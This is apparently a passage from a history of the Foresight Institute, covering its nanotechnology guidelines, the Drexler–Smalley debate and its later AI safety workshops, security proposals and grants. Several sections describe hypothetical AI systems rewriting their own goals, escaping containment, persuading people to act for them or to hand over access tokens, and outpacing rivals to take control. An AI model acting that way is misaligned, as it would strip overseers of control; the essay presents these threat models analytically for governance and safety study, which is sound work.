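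According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy in calling for a moratorium. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil considered the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. Martine Rothblatt proposed something in between, a treaty organisation with exclusive control of self-replication. Member states would prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly and screen customers for signs of misuse. This would provide the enforcement that Foresight's guidelines lacked, but it would not cover states that stayed outside the treaty.

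### From free-moving assemblers to factories

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need small, free-moving replicators, because fixed machines inside a factory could do the same work more simply and efficiently.

The proposed nanofactory would fit on a desk. Its smallest machines would join molecules into tiny blocks, and larger machines would join those into bigger blocks, a scheme Merkle had called convergent assembly. If each stage combined eight cubes into one twice as wide, about thirty stages would lead from a nanometre to a metre. Foresight said a machine removed from the line would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wished he had described molecular manufacturing this way sooner, because people would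 then have pictured something like a desktop printer instead of a swarm of "nanobugs".

The nanofactory design still allows self-copying. Drexler wrote in 2003 that nanofactories could build more nanofactories, and production could not grow exponentially otherwise. The new design is safer because a desktop machine can't move around and consume plants, and because its owner has to supply power, refined chemicals and a plan. But it does not prevent deliberate abuse, since a contained factory can still make weapons cheaply. Freitas and Merkle warn that irresponsible hobbyists might release replicators for the same reasons that people write computer viruses.

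Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines in 2004 to take account of the paper. The 2000 version had been a list of principles and design rules for replicators. In Version 4, which the Foresight Institute published as three scorecards, he told designers of manufacturing systems to use no self-replicating machines and allowed other uses only in "approved and controlled circumstances". The new version also covered the toxicity of nanoparticles, which were already on sale.

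The new position weakens the case against a narrow ban, because outlawing autonomous replicators would do industry very little harm if nobody needs them to make anything. Foresight still repeated the 99.99 per cent argument, but it was now mostly about enforcement and no longer about lost benefits.

Version 6, from April 2006, was more exact about what developers should avoid. It defined an autonomous replicator as a device with both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself. Non-autonomous replicators, which depend on outside control, might have uses in medicine, environmental monitoring and security. Jacobstein pointed to 137 design properties of replicators that Freitas and Merkle had catalogued, each a possible place for a safety control. He also took treaties more seriously, suggesting that better sensors could make them easier to verify, though he still endorsed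 none.

### Scorecards and adoption

Professionals, companies and governments graded themselves from 0 to 5 on each item of the scorecards, and nobody checked their answers. The maximum was 40 points each for professionals and companies, and 55 for governments. Jacobstein borrowed the idea from quality-control programmes, and it turned vague advice into questions that a laboratory could answer. But the items all had equal weight, so a professional who scored zero for designing a manufacturing system around self-replicating machines could still get 35 out of 40, or 88 per cent.

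Foresight had hoped that organisations sponsoring the research would adopt the Guidelines. The clearest endorsement came from Zyvex, a nanotechnology company whose president, James Von Ehr, also helped fund the Feynman Grand Prize. Von Ehr said that agencies, even military ones, should require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced work. Such a requirement would have supplied the leverage the NIH had and Foresight lacked. But Merkle worked at Zyvex, so its support shows little about how the Guidelines fared outside Foresight's circle.

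Jacobstein's 2006 history of the Guidelines lists many reviewers, several conferences and a mention at a Senate round table, but no organisation that had put them into practice. He admitted that explicit talk of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult", but said that Foresight had achieved its other goal of starting a discussion that policymakers could use. There is some evidence for this. Reynolds gave the Guidelines a section in a law review article on nanotechnology policy, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, endorsed an earlier version. However, all three writers belonged to Foresight's circle.

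Foresight also sought influence through standards work. According to its *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, from July 2005 it belonged to the American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. The work covered terminology, measurement, materials, and health and safety.

### Smalley's objections

These rules would matter only if assemblers were possible. The most prominent scientist to say they were not was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and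 not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours while the new bond formed. Enzymes and ribosomes work in much the same way, without fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) published the letter and three later ones in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

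Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, and chemistry in water can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its machines would keep the wrong molecules apart and press the right ones together, perhaps millions of times a second. Smalley thought this naive. He argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction unless other atoms surround and guide them as an enzyme does. He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

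Drexler was right to reject Smalley's argument about fingers. In Musgrave's calculations, removing a hydrogen atom required only one reactive tip. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment. It also describes an experiment in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction.

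Smalley's doubt about the length of the list was more serious. A manufacturing process needs more than a few reactions, and Drexler relied on theoretical analysis rather than tested reactions. The physicist Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield objected on different grounds, arguing that constant jostling and sticky surfaces at this scale favour soft machines like those in cells over the rigid miniature engineering that Drexler preferred. His argument allows for molecular machinery, but not necessarily the kind described in *Nanosystems*.

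The Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate* gives Merkle's count of the eight letters that the magazine printed in response. Five supported molecular manufacturing, one opposed it and two seemed sceptical. The count is weak evidence of what chemists in general believed, because Merkle was a partisan and letter writers are not a representative sample.

### What the government paid for

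President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000. Lane and Kalil, who had worked on the initiative in the Clinton administration, begin their account of its creation in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* with Feynman's idea of arranging atoms at will. Most of the money that followed went to new materials, electronics and other research on structures smaller than 100 nanometres. McCray describes dozens of new university and corporate programmes and a surge of public and private investment.

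In late 2003 Congress passed a law to increase this funding. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, reported that the study in the final version covered only "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already do. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

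Drexler said that scientists and companies wanted to protect their funding from public fear of gray goo, and so denied that the original idea could work. The Foresight Institute made the same charge against Smalley by name. There is good evidence that fear played a part. Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support, and he ended the debate by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

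But fear does not explain everything, since Clinton announced the NNI three months before Joy's article appeared, and Whitesides and other scientists had technical doubts of their own. Officials also had practical reasons to fund work that existing laboratories could start at once. Whatever Smalley's motives were, they don't determine whether he was right about the chemistry.

The National Research Council, which carried out the study, decided to consider the broader question anyway. Its committee explained that self-assembly alone could not make very complex products, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors and the chance of a fault rises with the number of parts. If one part in a million goes wrong at random, about 37 per cent of products with a million parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 with ten million parts will be. A practical factory would need to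 find and remove errors.

The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning silicon at the scale of atoms, and estimated that industry might reach that scale in about forty years if its progress continued. But it saw a "gulf" between laboratory results and the cheap manufacture of large objects from molecules. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the conclusion, in which the committee found the reliability of such systems very hard to predict and recommended experiments. Unlike Smalley, the committee did not call the idea impossible, but it did not accept calculations as proof. A later article in The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had yet gone to Drexler's approach, or even to the experiments the committee wanted.

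### A new name and a roadmap

In 2005 Foresight renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute. It was also promoting six nearer-term and more popular goals for nanotechnology, including clean energy, clean water and better health. Its main technical project in these years was a plan for reaching molecular manufacturing in stages, produced with Battelle, a non-profit research organisation that helps run several US national laboratories.

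Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) grew out of a meeting in San Francisco and workshops at the Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. The Waitt Family Foundation and Sun Microsystems, which Joy had co-founded, gave grants for it. Drexler was one of the technical leaders, and the steering committee included the Feynman Prize winners Nadrian Seeman and Fraser Stoddart. A critic, Richard Jones, also took part in the workshops. The document carries a notice that its contents are the contributors' personal opinions, which limits how much endorsement Foresight could claim from the laboratories.

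The roadmap recommended work that researchers could begin immediately. One path was to improve scanning microscopes, with tips that pick up and release known molecules and positioning finer than 0.1 nanometres. Another was to use large DNA frameworks as pegboards for proteins and other components, and then build artificial machines that assemble chains of molecules as ribosomes do. This was close to Drexler's 1981 protein route, with DNA added. The call to action set two goals, clean energy and better medicine, and did not discuss replicators.

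The roadmap also predicted that continuing Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer circuits, would require wider use of atomic precision, probably within fifteen years. When that period ended in 2022, chipmakers were still not placing individual atoms to specification. The institute had already dropped "Nanotech" from its name in 2009.

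## From nanotechnology to AI safety, 2000 to 2026

*Engines of Creation* treated AI mainly as something that would bring nanotechnology sooner. By 2000, some of Foresight's supporters saw AI as a danger in its own right. The institute's members had been discussing the dangers of AI for at least nine years when it dropped "Nanotech" from its name in 2009.

### Run-away AI

Foresight called its members' gathering of 19 to 21 May 2000 "Confronting Singularity", after the idea that machines might one day improve themselves faster than people can follow. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI", a session that the AI developer Peter Voss was to lead. Voss asked participants to assume that AI with human-level intelligence was possible and likely to arrive in five to thirty years. Such an AI could redesign itself better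 than people could and rewrite its own main goals. He found it hard to see how anyone could contain or outsmart it, since it might act directly or persuade people to act for it. The remaining question was whether anyone could predict or guide its goals.

Voss suggested working out which values a rational mind would adopt, studying how its surroundings would affect its view of humans, and asking whether deeply embedded motives would keep directing its choices. The first approach is the least promising, because a machine can reason well while pursuing almost any goal. The third is closest to what AI companies now attempt when they train models to have a particular character.

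J. Storrs Hall, who later became Foresight's president, was to lead a session called "Machine Rights". Hall doubted that fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would work, because an intelligent robot would look for loopholes, much as corporations hire clever people to get around tax laws. He wanted machines to want to do right, but admitted that moral philosophers could not agree on what ethics is. The list shows what Foresight planned to discuss, not what its members concluded. It also includes a session on computer security, subtitled "We're Not Even Close", a subject that became central to Foresight's work on AI two decades later.

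The day before the gathering opened, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced a long document called "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and one of Foresight's Senior Associates, hoped to take a printed copy to the meeting. The document explained how to build a "seed AI", a program that understands and rewrites its own source code. Foresight's new blog, Nanodot, reported the publication in its first post.

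Yudkowsky triumphantly announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Within a year he was giving more attention to safety. McCullagh (2001) described him in the *Wired* profile *Making HAL Your Pal* as a 21-year-old researcher at the Singularity Institute who was planning for the time when computers became far smarter than people.

The Singularity Institute also wrote guidelines, for "friendly" AI. Yudkowsky (2001) provided the background to them in *Creating Friendly AI*, and launched the finished version of that work a year and a day after Foresight published its Guidelines. Drexler, then Foresight's chairman, praised the work for starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. Foresight's Guidelines were plausibly a model, given the timing, the shared name and Yudkowsky's membership of Foresight, but this is unproven,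 and his preface presented the rules simply as the Singularity Institute's recommendations. The two codes also addressed different problems, since Foresight wanted to stop machines from spreading and Yudkowsky was concerned with a machine's goals.

### AI as a tool for nanotechnology

Foresight spent most of the next decade on nanotechnology. It returned to AI in January 2010, while Hall was president, with a conference on the "synergy" between molecular manufacturing and AGI. At the 2000 gathering, he had explained one half of that synergy, how AI could help design nanotechnology. Engineers already needed software to design microprocessors, and a nanofactory could build things with vastly more parts. People might evolve such designs by trial and error, but then they might be unable to verify the machines they most needed to trust, such as those that repair cells. Combining smaller parts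 that others had already tested might work better.

Hall also used the occasion to look back at the hopes of 1989. The Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that nanotechnology was "shaping up differently from the neat visions of those times".

Two small workshops followed, one in September 2016 on AI for scientific progress and one in May 2017 on AI for atomic precision. Both were about using AI to control matter. Three months after the second, Foresight held a workshop on AI as a threat.

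### The AGI workshops

Twenty-two people met in San Francisco on 10 August 2017 because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. They came from OpenAI, Google Brain and most of the main organisations then working on AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Tom Kalil, who had helped create the National Nanotechnology Initiative, also attended.

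Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reported that participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ran from 0 to 80 years. The estimate of zero assumed that civilisation counted as a superintelligence or that some primitive AGI already existed. Many participants put significant probability on AGI arriving within 25 years, and they did not dismiss an arrival in five to ten years, between 2022 and 2027, which seemed extreme at the time but no longer does. The group was sceptical of all these estimates, partly because people who talk mostly to one another can mistake a repeated opinion for independent agreement.

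Participants disagreed about how soon to build AGI, and their recommended dates ranged from "as soon as possible" to "never". One argument for speed was that hardware keeps improving, so an AGI that arrives later will have more computing power and could improve itself more abruptly. Another was that a leading developer could quickly build a limited system, just powerful enough to prevent a hostile takeover, and refine it afterwards. Like Drexler's old plan for the democracies to build assemblers first, this depends on trusting whoever is in the lead. Drexler instead proposed putting off AGI, perhaps indefinitely, and relying on many narrower AI services.

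The workshop therefore concentrated on dangers that mattered whatever the date: insecure computers, the misuse of existing or near-term AI, and a race between great powers. One suggestion for the race was to sort AI systems into green, yellow and red levels and ban those that improve themselves. Duettmann noted that inspectors could monitor hardware fairly easily but would struggle with software.

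A stranger suggestion was to enforce agreements with smart contracts, programs that carry out their terms automatically. A country that broke the agreement might trigger the release of its own state secrets. The threat would be credible because it would be hard to withdraw, but a bug or a hacker could set it off wrongly. Duettmann acknowledged that the idea resembled the doomsday machine of Cold War theory. The more conventional advice to governments included more money for AI safety organisations and more attention to cybersecurity and autonomous weapons.

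The next meeting, in 2018, listed 51 participants, more than twice as many as the previous one. Its subject was coordination among great powers, chiefly the United States and China. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, compared a race to AGI with the nuclear arms race and the space race and concluded that it might be harder to manage than either. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI promises commercial profit. Satellites can see enrichment plants and rocket sites, but inspectors cannot easily tell dangerous AI research from harmless research. The cost of developing AI also seemed to be falling, which would let small groups take part.

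The point about cost has held up poorly, because the most capable models need enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford and which satellites can see. Duettmann and colleagues had allowed for this by saying that the cost of AGI was unknown and might be very high. The need for such large data centres should make an agreement between governments easier to check than they feared, at least for training the largest models.

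They mainly recommended that countries cooperate early on concrete, low-stakes matters, so that habits and channels would exist when the stakes rose. They also wanted a community of experts who trusted each other enough to act quickly in a crisis. They warned that the word "good" could cause trouble, because a Western delegate might define good AI by individual rights and a Chinese delegate might not. None of the listed participants came from an institution in mainland China, so the workshop could do little to test this advice.

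By the third meeting, on 20 June 2019, one participant was from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) lists a next step for each session. Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI proposed a standing initiative to connect Chinese and foreign developers, arguing that laboratories might keep talking when governments did not. Another group suggested that researchers add a section on unintended consequences to their papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring a statement on broader impacts the following year, but others had been calling for something similar, so the requirement cannot be credited to the workshop.

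Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative proposed the most elaborate scheme. Computer chips would issue a token as proof of each piece of AI training, and everyone could see from a sudden jump in the number of tokens that somebody was pulling ahead. The scheme would work only among developers who used the chips and reported honestly, so it would not detect a secret project that did neither.

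Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reported on more than two dozen projects from an earlier meeting in Puerto Rico, at least a dozen of which had no clear leader or institutional home. He thought the projects mainly lacked capable people to run them, and that money was less of a constraint than elsewhere in the non-profit world. That shortage of people is a problem for any organisation whose main product is a workshop. Foresight brought together many people who were, or became, important in AI, including Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic. But their attendance is weak evidence of Foresight's influence, and they had plenty of other places to meet.

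### Security in place of control

Foresight then changed direction because other organisations had taken up AI governance. It said it preferred neglected subjects that suited the people it already knew. It had long-standing ties to experts in computer security and cryptography, so it held workshops in 2022 and 2023 to connect them with AI safety researchers. It held another workshop in 2023 on whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into software) as a possible route to safer AI. Around the same time, Foresight was considering whether to revive the meetings on coordination, because people again expected AGI sooner.

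*Gaming the Future* (2022), a book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, sets out the theory behind the new direction. They had presented a draft at the 2019 workshop under the title "Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation". The book starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it solves problems that no individual could. Civilisation has no goals of its own, but people mostly make trades that both sides prefer, so it tends to move in directions that suit them. The task is then to bring AI systems into this arrangement as participants and to stop any of them from using force. Many other writers on AI safety instead imagine a single superintelligence and ask how to give it the right values.

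That requires secure computers, since most dealings with AI are digital. One technique is capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s. On an ordinary computer, a program can usually do anything its user can. In a capability system, a program starts with no powers and receives an unforgeable token for each thing it is allowed to do. An AI assistant that books travel might hold one token for reading a calendar and another for spending up to $500. If a hacker takes the assistant over, or if it has bad goals of its own, it can misuse those two powers but cannot read its owner's email or delete files.

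The tokens are only as trustworthy as the operating system that checks them. Foresight's reports recommend seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. It also withstood a full-scale test by professional attackers. The proof assumes that the hardware matches its mathematical model, which Duettmann and colleagues acknowledged is not quite true.

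The larger obstacle is that the world already runs on trillions of dollars' worth of insecure software, and few companies will rebuild it from scratch. In 2017 Duettmann hoped that cryptocurrencies would lead to more secure software. A flaw in a cryptocurrency costs its users money at once, so weak systems should fail early and leave only "bulletproof" ones, which might then spread to the rest of the economy. The record since then is discouraging. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers, even though the underlying blockchain worked correctly.

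Another proposal was for the US National Security Agency to tell companies privately about the flaws it had collected in their products, and to publish any still unfixed after a deadline. The 2018 workshop's report suggests a deadline of twelve years. Few companies would hurry to meet it, and attackers could find the flaws in the meantime.

Some people at the 2017 workshop questioned whether better security was desirable. If the leading developer could disable a rival's computers, they argued, it could gain time for safety work without war. Others replied that such an attack would be destabilising, and the group did not settle the question. But secure systems would be useful even if every theory about superintelligence proved wrong. Duettmann predicted in 2017 that attack software would stop relying on stockpiled flaws and find new ones. In 2024 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep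 had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

### If one system pulls ahead

Cooperation among many systems works only while none of them can take what it wants. A company trades with its suppliers because it cannot take their goods by force. An AI far more capable than all the others might find flaws in any security they could devise, or talk people into handing over their tokens, and it would then have no reason to bargain. This is the most serious objection to Foresight's approach, because an AI that capable is what worries people most.

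Rough equality might not be safe either. At the 2017 workshop, critics of a world with many powers pointed out that technology advances unevenly, so each power will occasionally have a weapon that the others cannot yet stop. A power with such a weapon has a strong reason to strike first, because it knows its rivals will later have the same advantage. Even a small yearly risk adds up, so the balance lasts only if defence stays ahead of attack nearly all the time. If the chance of such an attack were 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 64 per cent.

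One reply is that no system is likely to get so far ahead. Drexler argued in 2017 that developers would automate AI research piece by piece, with one system writing code, another testing it and so on. AI could then improve very fast without any single machine being in charge. If someone later built a general-purpose agent, the rest of the world could use the powerful AI services it already had to keep that agent in check. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accepted most of this but thought that some services would become agents with their own aims, and wanted rules that would still work when they did. They were right to prepare for that, because AI companies have since built general-purpose models and used them as agents.

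Their other reply is that a bid for supremacy would endanger whoever made it. Rivals who saw one power about to gain control of everything might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Duettmann and colleagues therefore recommended strengthening decentralised forms of AI and studying arrangements that already divide power, such as the US constitution and mutual defence pacts. The risk of attack is a good reason not to seek a monopoly, but it does not protect anyone from a developer who ignores it or who gets ahead without meaning to.

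These replies make a runaway lead less likely but do not show what to do if one occurs. Good security would still gain some time in that case, because a system that has to break through many separate barriers is easier to notice than one that meets none. The approach works best alongside research on giving AI systems good goals. It cannot replace that research, although it was intended to "sidestep" the question of what it means to align software with human values.

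In 2019, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, led a session on how a world of many AIs could also go badly without any attack. If machines do most of the work, people will have little to offer in trade, and voluntary exchange will stop serving them. The group discussed insurance against losing one's job to automation. An insurer would invest the premiums in AI companies, whose shares should rise sharply when automation triggers claims. A local insurer that held shares in the wrong companies would still fail, so the scheme needs global reinsurance. It also helps only people who buy a policy while they still have a wage.

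### Grants and AI Nodes

Foresight's website now lists secure AI first among its six focus areas and nanotechnology fourth. Foresight also funds research directly through hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, which it calls AI Nodes. According to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, applicants can request any combination of grants, office space and computing power. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. It set monthly deadlines in spring 2026, but the latest call had a single deadline, on 31 October.

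A typical grant under that call is between $30,000 and $100,000, or six to twenty times the value of an annual Feynman Prize. This is still small for AI safety. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on one call for technical AI safety research, enough for 400 of Foresight's larger grants. A Foresight grant can support a researcher or a small team for some months, and applicants are asked for concrete results within one to three years.

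The stated purpose of the Nodes is to counter the concentration of computing power, talent and decision-making in a few places. The first part of the call is for "local compute", machines that individuals or communities physically own and control. Such machines could let people run AI models privately, and nobody else could switch them off. They will not change who can train the most powerful models, because $100,000 buys only a handful of the most advanced chips.

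This aim conflicts somewhat with the 2018 workshop's finding that widely scattered computing power is an obstacle to monitoring AI. The risk is slight at the scale of Foresight's grants, but local computing powerful enough to challenge the large companies would also concern inspectors.

The second part of the call is for work on coordination and accountability. It includes AI insurance, an idea Foresight had tried to apply to nanotechnology in 2000, and ways for independent institutions to assess the risks of AI. The third part is for science in which AI does most of the work, including automated nanotechnology, whole brain emulation and biostasis (preserving bodies for possible revival). Foresight describes this as work that a good transition to advanced AI would make possible. Not all the money should therefore be counted as spending on AI safety, even though reducing existential risk from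 AI is one of the selection criteria.

Foresight's staff read the applications first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. Applicants can also let Foresight share their proposals with another organisation, Lightcone Commons, which may evaluate them and consider adding funds. This gives some projects a second opinion before they start, but no outside evaluation of what Foresight's grants have achieved. The review takes about three months, so the winners of the October call will probably not hear until about the end of January 2027.
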